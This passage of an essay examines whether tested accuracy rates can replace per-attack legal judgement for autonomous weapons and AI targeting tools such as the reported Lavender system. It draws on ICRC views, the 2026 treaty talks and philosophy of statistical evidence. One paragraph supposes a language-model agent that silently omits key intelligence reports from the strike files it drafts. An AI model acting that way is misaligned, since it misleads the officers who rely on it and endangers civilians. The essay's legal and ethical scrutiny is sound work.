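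The two kinds of error also have different causes. A bomb drifts off course regardless of what it will hit, but a weapon designed to find military trucks will make most of its mistakes on vehicles that resemble them. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which would carry a high risk of striking similar trucks in which civilians are fleeing.

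The analogy is still partly right. Guided bombs sometimes lose their guidance and land far outside the usual circle, among people the commander had no reason to consider, yet the law still allows guided bombs. A commander can also make an autonomous weapon more like a bomb by using it only where everything it could strike is military. On a fenced airfield with no civilian vehicles, an error in choosing the target would at worst waste a missile on the wrong military truck.

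According to the ICRC, militaries typically aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars or warships, mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. A human supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. A good safety record under those conditions is weak evidence of how the same weapons would perform on a busy road with nobody supervising them.

### What a weapons review can establish

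When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States, which never joined the Protocol, also reviews its new weapons. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, before anyone has a particular attack in mind. An error rate over many decisions is suitable evidence for such a general judgement, and defenders of relying on one can fairly say that the law already leaves part of the question to general tests.

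Passing a weapons review doesn't make every use of the weapon lawful. For example, a soldier could still use an approved rifle to kill a prisoner. The ICRC distinguishes the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which a review can address, from the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which depends on the circumstances of each attack.

An average may not be enough even for the review. In the ICRC's view, a weapon avoids the first ban only if it can be used lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances. The weapon in the earlier example had a harm rate of 1% on average but 16.2% in towns. If its owner expects to use it in towns, the reviewers need the figure for towns and may have to approve the weapon for open country only.

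States must also conduct a new review when a modification changes how a weapon functions or what effects it has. The ICRC applies this to machine-learning software that changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. A new threshold does this too, because it changes which objects the weapon will strike. The method that adjusts the threshold after each outcome would alter the weapon after every strike, so reviewers would have to repeat their work each time or approve the whole range of possible thresholds in advance.

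It may not even be clear what the reviewers should examine. In September 2026, government experts at the UN talks agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, the sensor that finds a target, the software that confirms it and the weapon that strikes it may change with the circumstances. Sari adds that equipment which is not itself a weapon could come under Article 36 because it can contribute to an autonomous strike.

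A network of this kind would be hard to calibrate. Four types of sensor, three analysis programs and five weapons would give 60 possible combinations. Calibrating each one for a 1% error limit would take at least 99 labelled cases, or 5,940 in total. If engineers calibrated only the usual combination, the guarantee would not cover a strike in which a different type of sensor had replaced a broken one.

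### When the machine makes fewer mistakes than people

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that autonomous functions in weapons could reduce civilian casualties. If so, the duty of precautions might favour or even require an autonomous weapon. An attacker must choose the feasible means that minimises civilian harm, and the rule has no exception for means that work without an operator.

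The ICRC uses the same rule to argue that an attacker may have to choose a slower weapon that a person can stop. Both conclusions can be correct in different attacks, because which weapon would spare more civilians depends partly on the facts of each attack. Those who defend relying on a tested error rate therefore need figures for the place where the attack will happen.

Suppose a helicopter crew makes a harmful decision in 3% of cases, wherever it operates. The table compares this crew with the weapon from the earlier example, which makes 95% of its decisions in open country.

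| Who selects the targets | Harm rate in open country | Harm rate in towns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Weapon | 0.2% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Weapon in open country, crew in towns | 0.2% | 3% | 0.34% |

The weapon does less harm than the crew on average, but a commander who used it in towns for that reason would expose people there to more than five times the danger they would face from the crew. A commander who chooses between them for each attack gets a better average than one who always uses the weapon or always uses the crew. Here the per-decision duty and the aim of reducing total harm lead to the same choice.

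A machine's error rate should be compared with that of the people actually available, working under the same time pressure and with the same information. It would be unfair to compare a machine tested in clear weather with exhausted crews in fog, or a real machine with an ideal officer who never tires. The comparison should also include a person and a machine working together. Suppose one weapon has no stop function and strikes the wrong target 1% of the time, while another would strike the wrong target 1.5% of the time but has an operator who stops half of those strikes. The second is safer because the operator reduces its error rate to 0.75%.

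Making fewer errors than the available humans is also not enough to meet the legal standard, which is that of a reasonable commander. An army with careless crews can't meet it by buying a machine that performs slightly better. A lower error rate doesn't excuse a commander from considering a warning about the present target, such as a message that the "radar vehicle" is an ambulance.

### Technical features and probability distributions

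Armies could build a calibrated threshold into a weapon and argue that the threshold automates the necessary precautions. The ICRC addresses this type of argument when it discusses self-deactivation mechanisms, sensor-based fuses and other features that engineers may develop. In its view, the existence of such features "does not in and of itself" fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions.

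That position is persuasive because which precautions are feasible depends on the attack. The people who set a threshold can't know that a drone with a live camera will be free on a certain afternoon, or that postponing the strike by ten minutes would let a convoy of refugees pass. The words "in and of itself" also allow technical features to count alongside other precautions. The ICRC calls these features "directly relevant" when an attacker chooses between autonomous weapons, and says the attacker may have to pick the one that allows rapid intervention.

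A broader objection concerns weapons whose behaviour people can predict only as probability distributions, based on the inputs that users anticipate. The ICRC discusses one such case, complex swarms, which are groups of weapons that coordinate with one another and may behave in ways nobody planned. The ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a system. It concludes that machine-learning weapons of this kind would likely be indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful in any attack.

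If this objection applied to every weapon with uncertain effects, it would rule out bombs and artillery, whose scatter is also a probability distribution. Schmitt and Schauss even make probabilities part of the legal assessment. The objection is more convincing against weapons whose probability distributions hold only for anticipated inputs. A bomb scatters in much the same way over a village as over a desert, but a swarm that learns may behave quite differently in a new situation, and its users may not find out until it does.

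A commander learns even less from an average guarantee than from a probability distribution, because the guarantee doesn't show in which situations the mistakes occur. Engineers can also prove such a guarantee for a risk model that nobody understands. The ICRC, however, wants the user of a weapon to be able to understand, predict and explain its effects, and compares using one without being able to do so to firing blind.

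In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that explanations mainly help the people who design systems and find faults in them, and are far less relevant to those who deploy them. Wood considers good teamwork between people and machines more important, and warns that an explainable system may make its users overconfident.

This is a good reply to anyone who would ban a weapon merely because its inner workings are opaque. The handler of a bomb-detection dog doesn't know how the dog recognises explosives either. But besides the dog's overall success rate, a good handler knows which smells distract it and how long it can work before it tires. Commanders would need similarly detailed test results for a weapon, with separate figures for night, rain, smoke and the kinds of vehicle common in the area.

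### Whether "excessive" can be a number

Critics of quantification object that applying some legal terms requires a judgement that measurement cannot provide. The clearest case is "excessive", which depends on how much civilian harm a military gain can justify. Even with a perfect forecast that a strike will kill two civilians and destroy one radar, someone must still judge whether the deaths would be excessive.

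Deciding whether someone is a lawful target can require judgement too. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. If the thief wants to help the enemy, the theft is direct participation in hostilities, and the thief loses protection from attack while it lasts. If the thief wants to sell the weapons for personal gain, the thief keeps that protection. A camera would record the same movements in both cases. The ICRC concludes that assessments like this cannot be reduced to formulae or numerical values for a target profile.

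Defenders can answer that numbers can be useful without settling the whole question. US forces have used a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, to decide when a strike needs approval from a more senior commander. The cut-off triggers referral of harder cases, much as a risk score does, but doesn't define what is excessive. Numbers can also expose inconsistency, for example if one headquarters regularly approves strikes that another would refuse.

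Officers may get into the habit of approving any strike below the limit without asking whether the target is worth even one civilian life. A low limit reduces the harm this habit could cause, but officers still have to make that judgement.

AI agents built on language models could displace human judgement at an earlier stage. Suppose an agent gathers intelligence reports, decides which ones matter and drafts the estimate of civilian harm. An officer then approves or rejects the strike based on the agent's file. Although defenders can point out that junior staff have always prepared such files, an officer can ask an analyst which reports they left out, and the analyst also has legal duties. If tests show that the agent omits an important report from 1% of its files, the officer still has to find out whether this file is one of them.

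### Thresholds for regulators and judgements after the event

Some proposals use risk figures in regulation but not to judge each attack. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a framework inspired by the UN's climate panel. They rate a weapon's risks by likelihood and severity, then use the ratings to set thresholds for tolerable risk. A forum of varied participants would decide on the levels through discussion. They acknowledge that the global community whose tolerance should count is difficult to define.

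That difficulty matters a great deal in war, because the people who bear most of the risk may live in the country under attack and have no say in how much risk the attacker considers tolerable. A regulator's threshold still helps keep dangerous weapons out of service, but a commander with a permitted weapon must then decide whether to use it on a given road.

Hitoshi Nasu, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, distinguishes between applying the law during operations and judging compliance afterwards. During operations, soldiers need instructions they can follow quickly. An army could use test results to write some of these, such as a rule against activating a certain weapon within two kilometres of a town. An investigator who examines an attack afterwards has more time and must judge whether the commander's decision was reasonable given the information available then. Test results can help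 to show that it was reasonable to trust the weapon, but not that the commander read the latest reports. If those reports made it obvious that the strike would be unlawful, following the instructions is no defence.

Compliance with some rules depends on what a weapon can do. The rule against denying quarter forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC quotes Nasu's argument that deploying lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate capabilities to identify and spare victims of war would violate this rule. The ICRC itself says that attacking people with a weapon that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may violate it, depending on the circumstances, especially if an army uses such weapons in swarms or otherwise at scale.

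An average error rate is a poor test of whether a weapon can recognise surrender. If 1% of the soldiers a weapon encounters are trying to surrender, it can attack every soldier who surrenders and still meet a 1% limit on wrongful attacks. Testers would have to measure how often it spares people who surrender. They would also need realistic examples of the many ways soldiers surrender. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and fire.

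### Applying the three roles to each duty

A guarantee could replace the assessment of a strike, serve as evidence in that assessment, or be a condition for using the weapon. How well it can fill each role depends on the duty.

| Duty | Can a tested rate replace the assessment? | Use as evidence | Use as a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Only for recognising the object, where nothing civilian can match | Estimating the chance that a match is right | Maximum rate of false matches in each setting |
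| Choose means | No, because the options vary | Comparing available weapons | Minimum performance for any weapon on offer |
| Weigh harm against advantage | No | Forecasting part of the harm | Maximum expected deaths per strike |
| Cancel | No | Estimating the chance of stopping the weapon in time | Minimum reliability of the stop function |

A tested error rate comes closest to replacing an assessment in verification, because recognising a type of radar is a technical task with a right answer. Even then, somebody has to check what else is in the area. Suppose the weapon correctly matches 95% of radar vehicles and wrongly matches 1% of all other vehicles. In an area with three radar vehicles and ten others, it would make 2.85 correct matches and 0.1 false ones on average, so about 3% of its matches would be wrong. With 300 other vehicles instead of ten, it would make three false matches on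 average, so slightly more than half of its matches would be wrong, even though its test results were the same.

For the choice of means, a commander can use error rates to compare weapons, as with the crew and the autonomous weapon, if the figures come from similar conditions. But error rates don't show which alternatives are available that day. The weapon that is safest in the morning may not be the safest option in the afternoon, once a team with a live camera has returned from another mission.

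In the proportionality assessment, an error rate can improve the forecast of civilian harm but contains no information about the military advantage. The forecast may also miss indirect harm, which the ICRC counts if it is reasonably foreseeable, however distant or delayed. If engineers record only the deaths on the day of each strike, their measure of loss will leave out people who die weeks later because the strike damaged a hospital's power supply.

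A tested error rate is least able to replace an assessment when the duty is to cancel an attack, because that duty arises from facts that become apparent after the attacker has planned the strike. Tests can still show whether anyone would be able to act on those facts. If the radio link fails in 2% of flights and a backup mechanism fails in 1%, both fail together in 0.02% of flights, provided that the failures are independent. That figure would not hold if an enemy jammed both at once. Even a perfectly reliable stop function protects people only if a person or system notices the new facts, such as a bus beside the target radar.

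### The treaty talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. A December 2025 draft by the convention's expert group, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), would have allowed lethal autonomous weapons to be used only in line with existing rules, including those on proportionality and precautions. Under this wording, users would still have had to meet the duties that apply to each attack, however well the weapon had performed in tests.

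Later drafts gave more attention to performance. In a working paper on a draft from August 2026, the ICRC (2026) described requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and a ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The draft also required human judgement and control. Error rates would be obvious evidence of reliability but would not satisfy the requirement for human judgement.

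The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after three years of work. According to a United Nations transcript, the report sets out elements of a possible agreement but does not decide whether that agreement should be binding. Governments still interpret the text differently. Turkey said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the report's references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. A government that takes this view can still argue that a well-tested weapon needs little supervision.

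Political support for new rules was broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A proposed mandate for the next round of talks, released six days earlier, would have committed states to negotiating a treaty text, with a draft protocol by 2028.

The convention's review conference in November gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, but postponed the decision on whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents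 of binding rules, which around 100 countries supported.

The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a significant step forward. JURIST reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. According to The Express Tribune, some observers and former military officials said states should be prepared to consider negotiating outside the convention, where a single government could not block an agreement.

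## Acting against one person on the strength of a group accuracy rate

A radar vehicle is a military target because of what it is, but whether an army may attack a particular man depends on what he does or which armed group he belongs to. Sensors can rarely detect either, so an army that wants to attack thousands of individual fighters has to infer their status from other data, such as phone records. If those inferences are usually right, officers may be tempted to act on them without examining each man's case.

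Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a practice like this in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call. They said a system called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for people with similar characteristics.

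### The officers' account and the military's

About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender. They found Lavender 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved broad use of its lists. At one stage the lists contained 37,000 people, most of them suspected junior militants. A senior officer, whom the report calls B., described spending about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man.

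Another officer explained that "mistakes were treated statistically." Staff did not know whether the machine was right about a particular man, but they knew its overall record and went ahead.

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects this account. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and calls it "completely false" that such tools select targets autonomously. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. Its procedures require an analyst to examine each target independently and a commander to assess each strike. In its longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF adds that these tools can't be the sole basis for choosing a target, "regardless of how accurate they are".

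Some of the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an Israeli intelligence officer, footage of which was obtained by +972 Magazine. The officer described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, and said the military had used it in 2021. But the officer also stressed that people make the final decisions, so the lecture doesn't show how carefully analysts reviewed the names two years later. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

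RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

By the officers' account, an accuracy rate replaced the assessment of each person, while by the military's account, the database only informed an assessment that an analyst still made. The military's written rule does not allow an accuracy rate to replace individual assessment, so the dispute is mainly about whether its staff followed the rule.

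### What a 90% check can show

The exact size of the sample is not public. Suppose it contained 300 names, of which 270 were correct. The usual 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of the whole list is then

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 300) = 0.90 ± 0.034

or roughly 87% to 93%. For a list of 37,000, this means between about 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names. A sample of 300 is therefore large enough to give a fair idea of the total, provided that the staff drew it at random from the same list and judged each name correctly.

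The second condition is harder to meet because an error in the intelligence files, such as a phone number wrongly linked to a fighter, could mislead both Lavender and the staff checking its work. The outdated record of the school in Minab posed a similar problem.

The check also seems to have measured the wrong thing. The report says the people in the sample were checked for "affiliation with Hamas", although elsewhere it treats the 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, which employed many civilians. If 90% of the people on a list have some affiliation with Hamas, but 15% of those are clerks or rescue workers, only 76.5% of the list are fighters. One source who worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers, which would make such errors more likely.

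The accuracy rate might also change if the threshold did. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that the number of people listed depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Suppose the original threshold gives 20,000 names, 90% of them correct, and a lower one adds 10,000 more, 60% of them correct. The longer list is 80% accurate overall and contains 6,000 wrong names. A man added at the lower threshold has a 40% chance of being listed by mistake, and the original sample included nobody with a score as low as his.

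Errors can also cluster in ways that a small sample will barely detect. Suppose 5% of the people on the list have second-hand phones, and 60% of them are wrongly listed. If the error rate for everyone else is about 7.4%, the list is still 90% accurate. A sample of 300 would include only about 15 people with second-hand phones, too few to measure their error rate precisely. And people would look for the pattern only if they had already thought to record how each person got their phone.

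According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking only that the user was male would have missed all of these errors, but a reviewer could have caught many of them by finding out who was using the phone.

### Whether such a review can verify a target

Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, examines the reports under the law of armed conflict, but acknowledges that they are hard to verify. Her main concern is the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. If officers ever checked only that a person was male, they did not examine whether he was a lawful target. She advises spending more time on each of the system's recommendations, but notes that the law does not specify how much.

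No fixed number of seconds could be right for every case. Twenty seconds might be enough to recognise a man firing a rocket on live video. An army will often have time to check more when the target is a suspected junior fighter asleep at home, with no sign that he is about to attack. When it has that time, the rule on feasible precautions requires it to check more.

Andersin also distinguishes a person's identity from their legal status. Facial recognition can help identify a man in a doorway, and she suggests that a military with this technology may have to use it. But a correct match doesn't establish that he belongs to an armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities. A user who receives a face match and a recommendation still has to make that legal assessment. Time pressure makes this harder, because people tend to trust automated advice and stop looking for evidence against it.

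Andersin objects to fixed casualty limits for a similar reason. Officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each suspected junior militant, without weighing his military importance. The military denies assessing strikes by category. Andersin argues that a predetermined number cannot be used to judge whether harm is excessive, because that depends on the advantage of the particular attack. An army that relied on an accuracy rate and a casualty limit would therefore not have assessed whether the man was a fighter or whether killing him justified the expected deaths around him.

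She calculates that a 10% error rate on 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people unlawfully targeted if the army attacked everyone on the list. That figure is a better estimate of mistaken identifications than of unlawful attacks. Nobody has shown that the army attacked all 37,000 people. The duty to verify is also a duty of conduct, so breaches have to be counted separately from mistakes. If officers skipped a feasible check before every attack, they breached the duty every time, including in attacks on real fighters.

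### The gatecrashers and the red cab

Much of this criticism is that officers could have found out more. Philosophers of law have studied cases in which nobody can find out more, and the only evidence against a person is a high rate. The best known is the gatecrasher case, which L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in the 1970s. In the version in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012), 1,000 people attend a stadium event but only ten bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who attended. The probability that he got in without paying is 99%, yet most people feel that a court should not find against him on that basis alone. They would accept a video of him climbing the fence, even if it also had a 1% chance of error.

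Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, discusses two similar cases. In the first, a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She could not see its colour, but Red Cab ran six of every ten taxis in town that night. A civil court need only find that Red Cab was more likely than not responsible, and a 60% probability seems to be enough. In the second, two men who both want Summers dead shoot at him independently. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills Summers. The probability that Tice fired it is 95%, but Thomson expects readers to feel uneasy about convicting Tice of murder.

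Thomson thinks the statistical evidence lacks a causal connection to the fact it is supposed to prove. A witness's report that the taxi looked red has such a connection, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red. Evidence that Red Cab's drivers had a drunken party that evening would have one too, because the party would explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the taxis neither explains the accident nor is explained by the taxi's being red. Thomson calls evidence with the right causal connection individualised.

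Individualised evidence can be weaker than a statistic, because witnesses misjudge colours, especially at night. Thomson argues that a jury relying only on market share is merely lucky if its verdict is true. She wants jurors to be confident, to the degree the type of trial demands, that they have a fact that guarantees the truth of their verdict. Her guarantee is a fact about the particular accident, whereas a statistical guarantee bounds the error rate across many cases and allows some to go wrong.

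Thomson thinks that the more someone stands to lose from a mistake, the surer one must be of having such a guarantee. Her example is telling someone that there is cold chicken in the icebox. If being wrong would mean only a wasted walk to the kitchen, it is enough to remember putting it there that morning, but if being wrong would lead to something terrible, one should get up and look. An officer who relies on a list to kill a man is much closer to the second case.

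Enoch and colleagues explain the same cases using sensitivity, a concept from the theory of knowledge. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. If John had bought a ticket, the video would probably not show him climbing the fence, so a finding based on the video is sensitive. A finding based on the numbers is not, because the other 989 gatecrashers would still have been there without tickets and the court would still have found against him.

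They add that people react differently to the two kinds of error. If a good witness turns out to be wrong, we expect an explanation, such as poor light. If a court relied on a 70% market share and got it wrong, none seems necessary, because everybody knew the court would be wrong about 30% of the time. The officers' remark that the army treated mistakes statistically suggests the same attitude. This attitude has a practical drawback, because Lavender's reported errors did have explanations, and investigating a few of them could have shown the army that it needed to check who was using each phone.

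### Is a score evidence about one man?

John's case is unusually simple because the evidence would be identical for all 1,000 people. Lavender's defenders could point out that a score uses a man's own data, including his calls, contacts and movements, so it seems more like the video than the ticket count. But the reference class problem remains, because each person belongs to many groups with different rates. A score may only place him in a narrower group of people with similar data.

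Under Thomson's causal test, Mrs Smith's belief that she saw a taxi is not individualised evidence of a red taxi. A red taxi would explain her belief, but its colour played no part in making it look like a taxi. Similarly, a man's frequent calls to a Hamas commander are individualised evidence that he knows the commander, but not yet that he fights, because the commander's vegetable-seller brother might make the same calls. If the man's phone was also at a launch site each time someone fired a rocket from there, his being a fighter would explain the data much better.

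Some of the features Lavender reportedly used have little to do with the person being scored. The officers said it sometimes flagged people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who used a device that had once belonged to one. If a man's score rose because of calls made before he got his phone, those calls are evidence about its previous owner.

Sensitivity gives a test that engineers can partly measure. Imagine two systems, each applied to 1,000 men.

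| | System based on neighbourhood and age | System based on intercepted orders |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters listed | 900 of 900 | 450 of 500 |
| Civilians listed | 100 of 100 | 50 of 500 |
| Share of the list that is correct | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a civilian ends up on the list | 100% | 10% |

Both lists are 90% accurate, and checking several hundred names from each would not reveal a difference. The system based on neighbourhood and age lists every man in the group, so a fighter on its list would be there even if he had never fought. The output of the system based on intercepted orders is much closer to a good witness's testimony. That system leaves out nine civilians in ten, so a fighter on its list would probably not be there if he were a civilian.

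To measure the difference, testers must also check people they know to be civilians, but they may lack the data to do this. Andersin cites a 2021 assessment by an outside task force, which reported that the Israeli military lacked data to train its algorithms on what is not a target.

A low chance of listing a civilian is not enough either. In one of Andersin's examples, a facial recognition system searches 200,000 people and wrongly identifies 0.1% of them, or 200 people, as targets (her article mistakenly gives 2,000). If the system also correctly identifies 1,000 fighters, about one in six names on its list is wrong. An army therefore needs to know both the share of the list that is wrong and the share of civilians that the system lists.

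Even then, the 10% in the table is an average over civilians. It may be 2% for shopkeepers and 80% for commanders' brothers, and for a brother the score is not sensitive at all. Whether a score counts as evidence about a particular man depends on which of his data produced it and what else could explain them. An officer who sees only a score of 87 can't judge this, but could ask whether the man is related to the person he calls if the system also showed that the score rests on 40 calls to that person.

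The same test shows why a statistical guarantee can never be individualised evidence by itself. If an engineer proves that at most 1% of a system's proposals are wrong, the proof would be the same whether or not this man was a fighter. Only his score could depend on facts about him. The proof may still be a good reason to take that score seriously, just as a witness's record is a reason to take her testimony seriously.

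### The case for accuracy

Many writers reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. A court trusts a witness because people in similar conditions usually see correctly. If she is right 70% of the time, relying on her testimony carries the same 30% chance of error as inferring that a bus belongs to a company because the company has 70% of the buses. The philosopher Lewis Ross acknowledges that one could assess any evidence this way, and notes that the literature has no clear account of what makes evidence statistical.

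Thomson accepts much of this. Statistics can support a causal claim and can even be individualised evidence. If an employer's workforce has a very different racial make-up from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection of a particular applicant. Statistics also affect how far we should trust a witness. In her view, though, we then use them to judge how confident we can be that the taxi's colour caused the testimony, which differs from counting taxis. Her reply explains the difference convincingly, but it doesn't show that the difference justifies any additional mistakes.

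Enoch and colleagues think sensitivity explains our intuitions, but they deny that courts should give up accuracy for the sake of knowledge. They ask readers to choose which criminal courts their own children will live under. The first system convicts only on evidence that meets philosophers' standards for knowledge, while the second drops that requirement and convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. Their later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, develops this objection.

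Michael Pardo has proposed a different standard, safety, which requires that a finding could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) doubt that safety has the value Pardo claims, and again question whether the theory of knowledge should decide legal policy. Defenders of either standard have to explain why a person should accept a greater risk of wrongful punishment, or death, in exchange for better-grounded decisions.

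In war, refusing the more accurate method could mean many more mistaken attacks. If analysts working without a machine wrongly identified 15% of their targets and a machine 10%, relying on the analysts would mean 500 more attacks on the wrong person in every 10,000. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The military also says its tools improved accuracy. It told the Washington Post, in a statement carried by the NZ Herald, that they "minimised collateral damage". But it was describing a process led by people, so its claim does not support using the machine alone.

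A fairer comparison would include the machine with a proper check. Suppose a ten-minute check of who is using each phone would catch half of Lavender's errors. For 37,000 names with 3,700 errors, it would prevent 1,850 mistaken identifications and take about 6,200 hours, or 62 hours each for 100 analysts. Both those who care only about accuracy and those who insist on individualised evidence should want that check. The argument from accuracy supports acting on the score alone only if no further check is feasible, or if the delay would cause more deaths than the check would prevent.

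One officer did argue that verification was worth the time for senior commanders but not for junior militants, and he accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person. But attacking a junior militant brings less military advantage, so the army usually loses less by waiting. An army can also leave a man on a watch list and keep collecting evidence, whereas a court must reach some verdict when the evidence runs out.

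Enoch and colleagues give a practical reason to distrust statistical evidence, based on incentives. If a court would hold John liable whether or not he bought a ticket, the threat of liability gives him no reason to buy one. Similarly, if an army attacks men because of their relatives or second-hand phones, a man can't make himself safer by staying out of the fighting. That harms the civilians the law is supposed to protect, and it may also create more enemies for the army.

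### Many small risks

An army that requires strong individual evidence before each attack still has to decide how strong, because some risk of error will remain. One proposal is to set a threshold for each decision rather than for the average, for example that an officer must be at least 95% sure that the target is lawful. Smith and Jackson (2006) raise a difficulty for such thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*.

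Some moral theories absolutely forbid certain acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, even to save several others. In one example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Such a theory permits the shot if the skier is trying to kill them, but forbids it if the skier doesn't know about the danger. Nobody is certain which is true, so a defender of the theory might permit the shot if the skier is likely enough to be guilty.

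Suppose there are two skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people. The threshold for shooting is 95%, and each skier is independently 96% likely to be guilty, so each shot is permissible on its own. But the probability that both skiers are guilty is only 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.2%, so someone who shoots both has a 7.8% chance of killing at least one innocent person. If the threshold also applies to the pair, shooting both is impermissible.

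The total keeps growing with the number of acts. The table assumes that each target has an independent 4% chance of being innocent.

| Attacks | Chance of killing at least one innocent target | Expected number of innocent targets killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 7.8% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 55.8% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 98.3% | 4 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 40 |

Defenders of absolute rules could apply the 5% limit to the whole series. But after shooting one skier, the rescuer would have to let the other kill ten people, even though the evidence against both is equally strong. Two rescuers could each shoot one skier without exceeding the limit. What a person may do would then depend on how the rescuers divided the work.

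They could instead say that the rule covers only single acts, and deny that two permissible acts must also be permissible together. This keeps the threshold the same in every case, which suits a duty owed to each person. But the rule then sets no limit on the total number of deaths, so someone who follows it 1,000 times should expect to kill 40 innocent people and may still continue.

A third response is to give up absolute prohibitions and weigh the expected harm and benefit of each option. Totals then cause no special difficulty, because expected deaths add up. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that this approach may be hard to reconcile with absolute moral constraints, which the defenders wanted to preserve.

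A 5% limit on the whole series can also fail to prevent many errors with a shared cause. If a corrupted phone database has a 4% chance of making all 100 identifications wrong, the series stays within the limit, but the army risks killing 100 innocent people. An army that wants to control the total number of innocent people killed should therefore also consider the expected number and the worst plausible outcome.

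An army could limit the total number of expected wrongful killings, in addition to its duty to assess each target. With a 4% risk of a wrongful killing per attack and a limit of two, it would have to stop and review its methods after 50 attacks. Reducing the risk to 2% through better checks would allow 100. The limit would have to serve only as a reason to stop, and an officer could not use it to excuse a doubtful attack because the army had made fewer mistakes than expected that month.

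## The same question on the road, in policing and in credit decisions

Civilian regulators and courts also have to decide how much a good average record excuses. Robotaxi companies, police forces and credit agencies can cite statistics about their systems, but people complain about a particular car, scan or refusal. These disputes are easier to study than attacks in war because regulators and courts usually publish their reasons.

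### A good crash record and a closed freeway

Waymo's taxis in American cities had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, by the company's own count. Waymo found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company counts every crash, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

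Outside researchers reached a similar result with older data. Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study of 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles in four cities. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes overall, but the good results did not extend to Austin. Austin accounts for less than 8% of Waymo's miles to date, so a poor record there would barely change the overall figure. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that companies must report crashes but not mileage. Researchers can calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because it volunteers its mileage.

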